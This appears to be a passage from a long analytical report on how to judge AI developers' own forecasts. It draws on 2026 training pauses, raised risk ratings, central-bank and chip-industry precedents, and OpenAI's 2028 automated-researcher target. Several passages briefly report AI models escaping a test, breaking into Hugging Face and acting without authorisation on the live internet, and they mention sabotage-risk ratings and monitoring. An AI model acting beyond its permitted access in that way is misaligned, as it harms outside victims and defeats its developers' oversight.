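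OpenAI wrote that the slowdown brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring used extra compute equal to about 20% of the compute it monitored, but gave no figure for the total cost. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, adds that Altman still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time. Its revenue had grown 18% between the first and second quarters, which disappointed some investors, and its quarterly operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

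Liu reports that some readers of the announcement wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since nobody outside the company could tell the difference. Such an excuse is less likely here because the Hugging Face break-in was a real event with an outside victim. OpenAI also brought in outside groups to study the incident, but their review did not cover whether the company's reasons for the pause were complete.

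OpenAI's framework of April 2025 called for it to halt further development of a model with critical abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 it let some training and testing of Astra continue under its strictest security controls but kept a significant number of other tasks paused. This fits the framework if those controls were already adequate, which OpenAI judged for itself.

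Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic revealed that it too had paused training of unreleased models, for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents that came to light in late July, including the one with Mythos 5. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. The pause came within six months of Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, and nothing in its published policy had clearly required it. This suggests that alarm, concern for reputation or the views of staff can sometimes lead a developer to pause without a written promise. More than 1,100 employees of the leading companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary.

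Nobody can rely on unplanned pauses happening again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not case-by-case decisions. The pauses also came after the harm, since both companies stopped because their models had already got out of a test. A promise of the 2023 kind should have made them stop beforehand.

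OpenAI may have paused work again in the autumn, though the evidence for this pause is thinner. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026), from a French site that checks AI companies' claims, dates it to 25 September. OpenAI reportedly suspended training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models with no date for resuming, and four days later released a new model that it rated critical for cybersecurity. A company can evidently pause work on future models while still selling finished ones, so we can learn little from the word "pause" alone about how much the company gives up.

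On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Unlike the company's previous delay, this one did not follow an incident. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

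The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the later training run can probably use better methods and make up most of the lost time. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix its security.

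These events also test a forecast that Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic, made in April. He expected that the company would not let safety measures interfere much with its business, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week delay to its main project, days after it had offered shares to the public, could well meet that condition, depending on what "extended" means and on how much Anthropic gives up, which it has not disclosed.

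### Ratings that companies later raised

Outcomes can rarely show whether a risk rating was right, so the next best evidence is what the company said later. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote in its Roadmap that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models was "very low (though not negligible)". In August it changed its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low" but gave no numbers, so readers can tell that the estimated risk rose but not whether it doubled or grew tenfold. The October edition of the Roadmap still included the earlier sentence about sabotage, dated February.

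Ratings of research ability moved in the same direction. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold of being able to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had planned the new policy for a long time, so the timing doesn't prove that the difficulty of ruling it out caused the change. But because the lower threshold was removed, we can't know when Anthropic would have declared it crossed. The higher threshold went from not met in August to met in November.

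OpenAI's rating of Astra also rose, from "cannot rule out" in August to "critical" by September.

A steady rise like this doesn't necessarily show poor forecasting, because the risk from AI models can itself change. If the risk were fixed, a good forecaster's estimates should fall about as often as they rise, since a forecaster that expects to raise its estimate next month should raise it today. But Anthropic's August rating covered newer and more capable models than its February one, so the two ratings could both have been correct when it made them. OpenAI's two ratings covered the same model, but OpenAI presented the first as provisional.

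When Anthropic made its February statement about sabotage, it believed that its methods for assessing alignment and monitoring its models were good enough to support the "very low" rating. By the summer, one of its models had acted without authorisation on the live internet, and the company had paused training to strengthen its controls. No catastrophe followed, so the rating may well have been right, but Anthropic had been too confident in those methods.

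## Does publishing a forecast change what happens?

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome in two ways. The forecaster may work to make it come true, and other people may behave differently after reading it. Central banks seem to give some weight to their recent forecasts, and markets react to what the Fed publishes. Both effects are plausible for AI developers, but there is very little evidence of their size.

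### Sticking to a forecast

Imagine a central bank that forecast a policy rate of f and now, given the state of the economy, would prefer a rate of i*. If it dislikes both setting the wrong rate and contradicting its forecast, it will choose the rate i that minimises

(i − i*)² + φ(i − f)²

where φ is how much it minds missing the forecast. The total is smallest when 2(i − i*) + 2φ(i − f) = 0, which gives

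i = (i* + φf) / (1 + φ)

With a preferred rate of 4%, an old forecast of 3% and φ = 0.25, the bank sets its rate at (4 + 0.75) / 1.25 = 3.8%. Adhering to the forecast also makes the bank's forecasting look more accurate than it was. The forecast differs from the actual rate by 0.8 points, although the bank was a full point wrong about the rate it would prefer.

Mirkov and Natvik (2016), in *Announcements of Interest Rate Forecasts*, looked for this behaviour in New Zealand and Norway, whose central banks had published rate paths the longest. Their 2013 working version covers 51 quarters in New Zealand, from 1999 to 2011, and 25 in Norway, from 2005 to 2011. Because central banks also like to change rates gradually, the rule they estimated includes last quarter's rate, with a weight of its own:

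i = (i* + a × last quarter's rate + φf) / (1 + a + φ)

Nobody can observe i*, so they estimated it from factors such as expected inflation and how close the economy was to full capacity. They tried three versions of the rule for each country, and φ was positive in all six cases. The estimates imply that last quarter's forecast, or the part of it that could not be predicted from last quarter's rate, had a weight of roughly 20 to 35% in the bank's decision. In September 2010, for example, one version of the rule gave a rate of 2.5% for New Zealand. The bank had forecast in June that the closely related 90-day rate would be about 3.3%, and it kept its policy rate at 3%.

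The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The six estimates were between 1.7 and 3.3 times their standard errors, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2. An old forecast might also predict the rate because it contains information that the rule leaves out, such as the bank's worries about house prices. To check this, Mirkov and Natvik replaced their estimate of i* with the bank's latest estimate of the current quarter's rate. The weight on the old forecast then fell to 13% or less, and was negative in one of the New Zealand results. They also could not distinguish a bank that sticks to its forecast from one that wants to avoid surprising the markets.

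Only the forecast from the previous quarter had a consistent effect, so central banks might forecast the next quarter so well partly because they stick to their published forecasts. That is probably not the main reason, since British investors in Goodhart and Lim's comparison did about as well over the same horizon without any power to set the rate.

### When other people respond

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so change the outcome. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a public forecast can still come true if it allows for people's reaction.

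Suppose a developer publishes a forecast that an AI milestone is f months away, and the milestone actually arrives in y = 12 + 0.5f months. A shorter forecast brings the milestone closer, perhaps because investors provide more money or rivals work faster. If the developer publishes 24, the milestone arrives in 24 months and the forecast is correct. If it publishes 18, the milestone arrives in 21 months, which is three months later than forecast but three months sooner than if it had published 24. A developer that cares more about speed than about its forecasting record might prefer to publish 18.

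Other reactions would give the same forecast of 18 months a very different record:

| Reaction to the forecast | Forecast that comes true | Outcome if the developer publishes 18 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: y = 24 | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| A short forecast speeds up progress: y = 12 + 0.5f | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| Completely self-fulfilling: y = f | Any | 18 | 0 |
| A short forecast slows progress: y = 36 − 0.5f | 24 | 27 | 9 |

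In the last row, the forecast is partly self-defeating, which could happen if a forecast of a short timeline alarmed regulators. The developer has the same technical knowledge in every row, but its forecast error ranges from zero to nine months.

A correct forecast always exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple proof. In a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal.

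If the response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, a correct forecast can be impossible. Suppose legislators impose rules that delay the milestone to 30 months if the developer forecasts less than 24, and otherwise leave it to arrive in 18. No forecast can then come true. Anthropic's rule about AI research has a similar threshold, because merely expecting the pace to double triggers new duties. If those duties slowed research enough, the expected doubling would not happen. There is no clear sign of that so far, and even Anthropic's six-week training delay, which may have had nothing to do with the threshold, should slow progress only slightly.

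Finding the correct forecast is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know exactly how people will respond, including how much they will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

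The direction of the response also depends on who is responding. Palacio-Vera's own model has "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy are hermits, and depositors who join a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a published forecast can come true even if it would have been wrong if kept private. A bold AI forecast probably reaches both trackers, such as investors who buy whatever others seem likely to buy, and others closer to hermits, such as start-ups that leave a market because a large developer is about to enter it.

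### Good records without foresight

A forecaster who influences outcomes can have an excellent record and still tell people nothing useful. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always learn to make forecasts that match outcomes on average, however people respond to them, but that such forecasts may explain none of the differences between outcomes.

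Suppose funders back research projects according to their published chances of success, and each project succeeds with exactly the published probability. A forecaster who gives every project a 50% chance will be right on average, since about half will succeed, but readers can't tell from the forecasts which half. Another forecaster could pick five of ten projects at random, give them a 100% chance and give the rest 0%. All ten forecasts would come true, although this forecaster knew nothing about the projects.

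Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of predicting well "learning" and "steering". A record of hits and misses cannot distinguish them, because it does not include what would have happened if the forecaster had published a different forecast.

### Do people learn from the Fed?

In *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, Nakamura and Steinsson (2013, revised 2018) studied how people respond to the Fed's announcements, using the change in expected interest rates during the 30 minutes around each one. Forecasters raised their growth forecasts after an unexpected rise in rates, even though higher rates should slow growth. Nakamura and Steinsson concluded that people took the rise as a sign that the Fed had seen a stronger economy. They attributed about two-thirds of the response of inflation-adjusted interest rates to this kind of learning.

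In *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, Bauer and Swanson (2023) argued that the Fed and private forecasters were reacting to the same public news. After a strong jobs report, forecasters expect more growth, and the Fed may raise rates by more than markets had expected. The eight announcements that most influenced the earlier result all came in months when the economy was clearly strengthening or weakening. Once Bauer and Swanson accounted for economic news, higher rates went with lower growth forecasts, as textbook theory predicts. They also surveyed the 52 forecasters in the panel used in these studies, who generally said they didn't revise their forecasts after Fed announcements or revised them in the textbook direction. The same objection weakens the evidence from Campbell and colleagues that forecasters had treated the Fed's guidance as Delphic.

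Economists still disagree about why earlier news predicts interest rate surprises. Bauer and Swanson think markets are learning how strongly the Fed reacts to news. In *Interest Rate Surprises When the Fed Doesn't Speak*, Miranda-Agrippino and Williams (2026) found that earlier news predicts the surprises that follow inflation and jobs data, when the Fed has announced nothing, just as well as those that follow Fed announcements. They concluded that learning about the Fed's behaviour is at best a partial explanation.

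There is better evidence that the Fed's published projections move expectations, whatever the reason. *When the Fed Reveals Its Hand* (Martinez and Sinclair, 2025) found that since 2013 market surprises have typically been two to three times larger at meetings where the Fed publishes projections than at other meetings. It compared the projections with a survey of what investors expected them to be, and the differences accounted for essentially all of the gap. Private forecasters also changed their inflation forecasts in response.

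For AI, the dispute mainly shows that investment can rise after a developer publishes an optimistic forecast without the forecast being the cause. The developer and the investors may both be reacting to the same impressive new model. Economists can at least compare Fed announcements, which come at fixed times, with expectations from just before. AI developers publish forecasts whenever they like, often along with other news. OpenAI announced its research intern target in the same livestream as a new corporate structure and plans for roughly $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure, so it would be very hard to isolate the effect of the target.

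### The chip industry's roadmap

The best-known technology forecast that helped make itself come true is from the semiconductor industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. American chip companies began publishing a joint roadmap in the early 1990s, and European and Asian companies joined later in the decade. The roadmap set out how small the features on a chip should be in each future year and marked the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve.

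Making a new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and design software, mostly from different companies. A supplier that is ready two years too early or too late has no customers. The roadmap gave these companies a common date. In Palacio-Vera's terms, the companies were trackers, since each one's best plan was to be ready when it expected the others to be.

Competition then made some of the dates wrong, because each company had a reason to beat a date its rivals were also aiming for. The 1994 edition forecast features of 0.18 micrometres for 2001, but leading companies were making such chips in 1999. The roadmap may therefore have helped to sustain the trend while making its own schedule too slow.

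Nobody can say how much slower progress in chips would have been without the industry's joint roadmap. The trend was more than 25 years old when the roadmap began, and chipmakers had strong commercial reasons to continue it. The roadmap was also a shared plan by companies that depended on one another, whereas an AI developer publishes its forecasts alone and many of its readers are competitors. The developer's suppliers of chips and electricity may be more like the companies that shared the roadmap, because they have to decide years ahead how much to build.

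### What the evidence shows for AI

OpenAI appears to have organised much of its research around automating research. Before the intern deadline, Heaven reported that the company was "throwing everything into" building a fully automated researcher. This is a journalist's description, not a record of how OpenAI moved its staff or computing power. It also doesn't show whether publishing the goal made a difference, since OpenAI would presumably have worked hard on its main research goal even if it had kept the date secret.

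Anthropic met three of its safety goals within a week of their target dates, which is a small sign that it worked to the deadlines it had published. These were fairly simple tasks that Anthropic controlled, so the pattern may not extend to difficult research. Working to a published deadline is useful for a safety goal, because the point of publishing the goal is to get the work done.

There is less evidence about investors. When Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet its threshold for AI research, they may have taken this as good news about its technology or bad news about future restrictions. Its shares were not yet trading publicly, so there was no market price to show which interpretation was dominant. The price range in its November filing reflects everything investors knew about the company, including its sales, so it cannot be used to isolate the effect of a single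 forecast.

Evidence about how rivals respond to forecasts is mostly indirect. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment show that the company expects rivals to react to information about its progress, but not that any rival has sped up because of a forecast. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 came close together, but both followed security incidents. Better evidence would be internal documents showing that a company changed its budget or schedule because of a date in a competitor's published forecast.

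Some warnings are meant to prevent what they predict. If a developer warns that criminals will misuse its next model and then blocks the misuse, the warning may look like a false alarm even though it worked. Prevention doesn't seem to explain the outcome of Google DeepMind's 2025 warning about cyberattack abilities, because better safeguards around a model should not by themselves make it less capable.

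### What a hit is worth

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, so it also changes what we can learn about the forecaster from a correct forecast. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, gives the example of an election with three voters, A, B and C. An analyst believes that A will vote for candidate X, and so predicts that X will win. If the analyst doesn't publish the prediction, each voter decides by tossing a coin. X then wins with probability 3/4 if the analyst is right about A and 1/4 if the analyst is wrong, so X is three times as likely to win if the analyst is right.

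Now suppose the analyst publishes the prediction and B decides to vote for X because of it. X is certain to win if the analyst is right about A, and wins half the time if not. The ratio falls from 3 to 2, so X's victory is weaker evidence that the analyst was right. With other reactions to the prediction, Kopec gets ratios of 4, which makes the victory stronger evidence, and 3/4, which makes it evidence against the analyst's belief. If publication guarantees the result, the ratio is 1 and the victory is not evidence either way.

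When a developer works to make its own forecast come true, a correct forecast is usually weaker evidence of good foresight. Suppose a developer with good foresight would be right 80% of the time and one with poor foresight 40%, so a correct forecast is twice as likely from the first. If both then work hard to meet their dates and can choose a convenient definition of success, their success rates might rise to 96% and 80%, making a correct forecast only 1.2 times as likely from the better forecaster. A miss becomes stronger evidence of poor foresight, because the poor forecaster used to miss three times as often as the good one (60% against 20%) and now misses five times as often (20% against 4%).

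A central bank can move its interest rate towards its forecast, but it cannot redefine the rate. OpenAI had more than ten months to work towards the research intern it had forecast, and it published the definition it used to judge success at the same time as the result. Its success is decent evidence that it can pursue a research goal, but weak evidence that it can foresee developments it is not trying to bring about.

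## How should outsiders discount a self-forecast?

An outsider should judge each of a developer's statements separately, by how much more likely the developer would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. By that standard, a report that a project is on track is very weak evidence, but an admission that hurts the developer can be strong evidence.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Restate the claim so that it can fail.
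2. Decide whether it is a prediction or a promise.
3. Note how far ahead it looks.
4. Find a base rate, meaning how often similar claims have come true.
5. Ask which way the developer gains from being believed.
6. Adjust the base rate for the statement.
7. Combine the result with outside forecasts.

### Before the arithmetic

A claim can be proved wrong once it has an event, a deadline and a possible judge other than the developer. Greenblatt's work for Redwood Research on Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI is a good model. He turned the forecast into three abilities and a test date. He also looked for predictions for earlier dates that Anthropic expected to come true and he did not, so that he could find out sooner who was right. Anthropic had published almost none, so he made his own by taking *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, and shortening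 its timeline to 60% of its original length. A restated forecast should keep to the wording the developer used on the day it made the forecast.

The evidence that matters depends on whether the claim is a prediction or a promise. The reader needs to know what the developer could have known when it made a prediction, or what it would lose by breaking a promise.

Outsiders should give a developer's private information less credit the further ahead the forecast looks, because that information probably becomes less valuable at longer horizons, as it does for central banks.

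The hard part of finding a base rate is deciding which claims are similar. Without the short-notice threshold warnings, three of the six scored claims came true, and those three were fairly modest. For an ambitious target two years away, it seems reasonable to start with a probability below 50%.

### What a statement adds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. It is simplest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

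new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks a developer has a 30% chance of meeting a target, and that the developer would say "on track" 95% of the time if it were going to meet the target and 60% of the time if it were not. Out of 1,000 such targets, the developer would meet 300 and miss 700. It would say "on track" for about 285 of the first group and 420 of the second, so 285 of the 705 statements would be correct. Hearing "on track" should therefore raise the reader's estimate by only about ten points, from 30% to about 40%.

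Suppose the claim is that a model has crossed a threshold that brings burdensome duties, and that the developer would admit this half the time if it were true and 2% of the time if it were false. In 1,000 such cases, 300 of them true, that gives 150 correct admissions and 14 mistaken ones, so an admission raises the estimated probability that the model has crossed the threshold from 30% to about 91%.

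| Statement (illustrative numbers) | Chance if true | Chance if false | Estimate after the statement | Estimate if the developer doesn't make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "On track" | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| "We have crossed a costly threshold" | 50% | 2% | 91% | 18% |

The last column shows the effect of silence. If a developer almost always says "on track" when it can, its silence lowers the estimated probability that it is on track from 30% to 5%. Silence about a threshold with unwelcome consequences for the developer is much weaker evidence that the threshold hasn't been crossed, because this developer would keep quiet half the time even after crossing it.

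The developer's incentives mainly affect the "chance if false" column. If a false admission would bring only trouble, 2% may be about right. But if investors would read the same admission as proof of a technical lead, the developer has some reason to make it early. If the chance if false is 20% instead of 2%, the admission raises the estimate to only 52%. Anthropic's November statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research falls between these cases because it appeared in a document for investors.

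Outsiders can also get the incentives wrong. Some respondents to the forecasting survey that Epoch AI helped review expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, the set of hacking tasks, because these would bring scrutiny. This expectation was plausible, but Epoch AI thinks it is partly why the median forecast was 20 points too low.

Outsiders can also give a forecast too much weight because it is repeated. If a company says "on track" at five events in a year, multiplying the odds once for each statement would raise the estimate from 30% to 81%. The five statements together deserve little more weight than one, because they come from the same people with the same incentives and mostly the same information.

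### Corrections that other fields use

Forecasters in some fields can use the record of past forecasts, rather than guesswork, to correct a new one. One method is to shrink the forecast by the slope (β) from a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression of past outcomes on past forecasts. If β is 0.4, the reader accepts 40% of any difference between the new forecast and the usual one.

American meteorologists have used regression to correct forecasts since the 1970s, after Glahn and Lowry (1972) described the method in *The Use of Model Output Statistics (MOS) in Objective Weather Forecasting*. The method suits weather because each station has a new forecast and outcome every day, and the physics of the atmosphere stays the same from year to year.

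Corrections based on past errors are less reliable for economic forecasts. Going by the European Central Bank's record before 2008, an outsider would have added about 30% to its inflation forecasts. After 2010, that correction would have raised a typical forecast of 1.6% to about 2.1% and nearly doubled the error, because inflation was lower than forecast.

Forecasters of large construction projects use a cruder method that needs less data, called reference-class forecasting. They ignore the details of a project, collect similar past projects, and look at how far those projects' costs or completion dates missed the original estimates. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggested the idea in 1979, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned it into a working procedure.

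The British Treasury adopted a version in its 2003 guidance on optimism bias, using a review of 50 large public projects by the engineering firm Mott MacDonald. Officials add a percentage to the project team's estimates. They start near the top of a range and come down only as the team shows that it has dealt with particular risks:

| Type of project | Addition to time | Addition to capital cost |
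|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1–4% | 2–24% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3–25% | 6–66% |
| Equipment and development | 10–54% | 10–200% |

The project team therefore has to justify a smaller discount. The ranges are also widest for developing something new, and AI research is closer to that than to constructing an office block.

Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI produced more detailed figures for British transport projects in 2004, using about 250 earlier ones. A rail project needed 40% added to its budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 57% for an 80% chance. The promoters of a planned Edinburgh tram line had estimated £320 million, including a contingency. Replacing that contingency with the rail uplifts gave £357 million for an even chance and £400 million for an 80% chance. Edinburgh eventually opened a shorter line, on a partly different route, for more than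 £770 million. The change of route makes this an unfair test, but a standard uplift doesn't cover an unusually large overrun.

The evidence for reference class forecasting in general is better. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared it with the common alternatives on real projects and found that it forecast both cost and duration best. Outsiders can also use it without deciding whether a project team was lying or merely hopeful, which is useful when the same question comes up about AI companies.

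Company earnings forecasts are the closest match to AI developers' self-forecasts in their incentives. Managers know more than investors about next year's profit, and they gain or lose depending on what investors believe. In *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, Rogers and Stocken (2005) found that managers were more willing to slant a forecast to suit their motives when investors would find the bias hard to detect. The motives studied included lawsuit risk, managers' own share trading, financial distress and competition. Investors seemed to allow for predictable bias in good-news forecasts but not in bad-news ones.

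An AI developer's warning can be self-serving, just as a boast can. People probably assume that the boast is self-serving and the warning is sincere, much as investors do with companies' profit forecasts. Unlike readers of AI forecasts, though, investors can check a forecast against audited profits within months and compare it with forecasts from thousands of other companies.

### Why the AI record can't support a precise correction

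If the nine settled forecasts were a random sample, six hits would give a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 93% for the true success rate. They are not a random sample, so even that range is too narrow.

A longer list of forecasts doesn't remove the problem. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real progress with the pace in their own scenario, which contains many numerical predictions. They found that AI was moving at 58–66% of the predicted pace when they averaged by category, 75% when they averaged over individual predictions, and 84% when they took the median. If the scenario puts an event 24 months after its start, that event arrives after 41 months at 58% of the pace and after 29 months at 84%, so the choice of average moves the date by a year.

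The correction then went out of date. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which suggested moving its dates later. In November the same group's new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was now speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. The two measures differ, but a reader who had just learned to lengthen every timeline by a third would have been adjusting in the wrong direction.

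Readers can still sort developers' statements into those that need almost no adjustment, a moderate one or a large one. The evidence supports estimates only to about the nearest ten points, so it can't justify a correction as precise as multiplying a company's dates by 1.35.

### The target of March 2028

OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a good test of the procedure because it is important and still open, and it has already changed. The Decoder reported that Pachocki, at the October 2025 livestream, described a fully autonomous researcher that could run its own research projects. Altman added that the company "may totally fail". Eight months later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that AI, in tandem with staff, might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by the same date. In September 2026 OpenAI described the goal as a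 system that can work "under human supervision".

These are three different claims, and each needs its own test:

| Version | A test that could fail by 31 March 2028 |
|---|---|
| October 2025: fully autonomous | AI systems at OpenAI choose, run and write up research projects lasting several months without human help, to a standard that outside researchers judge equal to its staff's |
| September 2026: supervised | AI systems complete most such projects, with people setting the direction and checking the results |
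| June 2026: a significant fraction | AI does at least 30% of OpenAI's research work, by a measure fixed in advance |

The thresholds are invented, and OpenAI might object to them, but without something like them no result would count as missing the target. OpenAI may already be close to meeting the June version. In August its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and a lenient judge could call that a significant fraction.

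OpenAI's target is mostly a prediction and commits the company to very little. The closest OpenAI comes to a commitment is saying it will slow or stop development if it can't make its systems safe enough. It could therefore miss the target by choice, and a fair grader would record that separately from a technical failure. OpenAI announced the target 29 months ahead, and nearly 16 months remain, which is long enough for new training methods to matter more than anything the company knows today.

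For the autonomous version, a 30% probability is a defensible starting point, somewhat below the three-out-of-six rate for comparable forecasts because the claim is much bolder. As another rough check, adding the Treasury's range of 10–54% to the 29 months moves the date to between mid-2028 and mid-2029. However, OpenAI declared its research intern finished on time.

It is unclear whether OpenAI gains more from bold or cautious forecasts. 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, points out that the June plan appeared on the day OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for a share offering, and doubts that this was a coincidence. The timing is a reason to expect exaggeration. Yet the June wording was the weakest of the three, which is odd for a sales pitch, though lawyers preparing a share offering might well have wanted it. According to Kahn, Pachocki also called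 on AI companies in September to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, which a chief scientist would be unlikely to do if he only wanted to impress investors.

OpenAI's September statement that it was making "strong progress" towards the target is an ordinary "on track" claim. With the earlier illustrative figures, it raises a 30% estimate to about 40%.

### Adding the outside forecasts

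The outside forecast closest to the autonomous version is for what Lifland and colleagues call a Superhuman AI Researcher. A company has one when it would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters in the November update thought this would probably arrive during 2027. Most of their simpler extrapolations gave dates in the second half of that year, but one based on how much faster staff say they work gave mid-2028.

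That forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and it covers whichever company gets there first. Suppose, for illustration, that "probably in 2027" means a 65% chance by the end of March 2028, that OpenAI would have such a system by then in 80% of those cases, and that there is a 75% chance of no major slowdown. Then:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.39

A small restriction wouldn't count as a major slowdown, and only a broad pause would be likely to change the odds much. When OpenAI limited work on its Astra model in August, its computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week, but researchers moved enough work to other models to offset about 85% of the drop.

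Other outsiders disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports a spring 2026 poll by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050. That milestone is much broader than automating AI research, and the poll preceded METR's assessment. After that assessment, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, while Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

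Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people changed their minds too fast. One of his arguments is that progress in automating AI research is weak evidence that the result would be superhuman at everything else. That doesn't affect OpenAI's target, which is only about AI research. His other argument, which does affect the target, is that growth in the computing power available for experiments probably caused much of the acceleration at Anthropic. If so, AI has contributed less than METR guessed, and the extrapolations to 2027 start from too high a point.

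The 40% from OpenAI's statement and the 39% from the outside forecast do not independently confirm each other, and their close match is largely due to which numbers were chosen. The outside forecasters also rely on developers for much of their evidence, including surveys of Anthropic's staff, a chart of how much of its research Anthropic has automated, and METR's reading of Anthropic's internal data. A reader who adopts their forecast and then raises it because the companies sound confident has counted the same evidence twice.

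About 35% seems right for the autonomous version, after allowing for Tadepalli's objection and for forecasters who revised their own dates sharply within three months, though anything from 20% to 50% would be reasonable. The estimate might be 65% for the supervised version and 90% for the "significant fraction" version. These figures are judgements, but they depend far more on the forecast's wording than on any discount for OpenAI's incentives, which moved the estimate by a few points.

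OpenAI is therefore quite likely to announce in early 2028 that it has met its target, whether or not a fully autonomous researcher exists. Its agents recently still needed help with most day-long tasks. If OpenAI is on course to build such a researcher, they should be finishing projects of several weeks without help by about the middle of 2027.

### Would discounting have missed the real warnings?

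Some of the developers' most alarming statements proved right, and a reader who routinely discounted their claims would have been slow to act on them. In a recent example, from August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project needed to estimate how much AI was speeding up programmers at the leading companies. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold speedup in April. Kokotajlo thought they were probably biased upwards, gave weight to more cautious researchers, and used a factor of two. He also assumed that the gain above normal speed would double every five months, although the staff surveys suggested about three and a half.

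In the group's simple model, full automation of coding arrives when the speed-up reaches about 20, so the gain above normal speed has to reach 19:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ present gain)

Kokotajlo's figures give 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1), or about 21 months. The staff's own figures give 3.5 × log₂(19 ÷ 3), or about 9 months, so discounting the insiders added about a year. Kokotajlo's forecast was the most aggressive in the group, yet his full model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's findings implied by November. The discount now looks too large, though it may yet prove sensible if Tadepalli is right about the cause.

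But the procedure discounts a statement least when making it burdens the developer. OpenAI's 2025 warning that its coming models would reach its "high" level for biology was such a statement, because that rating would oblige it to add safeguards. With the illustrative figures for this kind of admission, a reader who started from the survey's median of 30% would have raised their estimate to 91%. Even a suspicious reader, who thought there was a 10% chance of OpenAI saying this if it were false, would have reached 68%, and the warning came true. The same reader would have been too worried by Google DeepMind's cyberattack warning that year, but at odds like these we should expect some warnings not to come true.

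A warning can also be worth acting on when the danger is unlikely. Suppose that preparing for a danger costs $1 million, being caught unprepared costs $20 million, and preparation prevents the whole loss. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of the danger is above 5%, so a reader who discounts a developer's warning from 60% to 20% should still prepare. The discount changes the decision only when the precaution is expensive compared with the harm, as a long halt to all AI development might be for someone who thinks the danger is modest.

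## Which rules would make self-forecasts more informative?

The most useful rule would require every developer to answer the same dated questions with probabilities, at fixed times, and would have someone else record and score the answers. No law in force in December 2026 does this, although a European code requires one of the forecasts such a rule should cover. The best evidence on what works comes from governments and central banks, which have spent decades trying to make official forecasts more honest.

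### Printing past errors beside new forecasts

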